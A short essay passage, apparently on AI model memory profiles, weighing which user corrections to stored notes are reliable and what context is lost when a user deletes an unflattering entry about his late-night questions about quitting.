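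Users are also better judges of some entries than of others. The nurse knows where she works and whether she was buying tea for a friend, so the assistant should accept those corrections. But suppose the programmer's profile says that he usually asks about quitting after a bad night and drops the subject within two days. He might find this insulting and delete it, which is his right, and he'd probably be happier with the assistant afterwards. The next time he asked at one in the morning whether to resign, though, the assistant would no longer have the note that might have led it to suggest waiting until the weekend.
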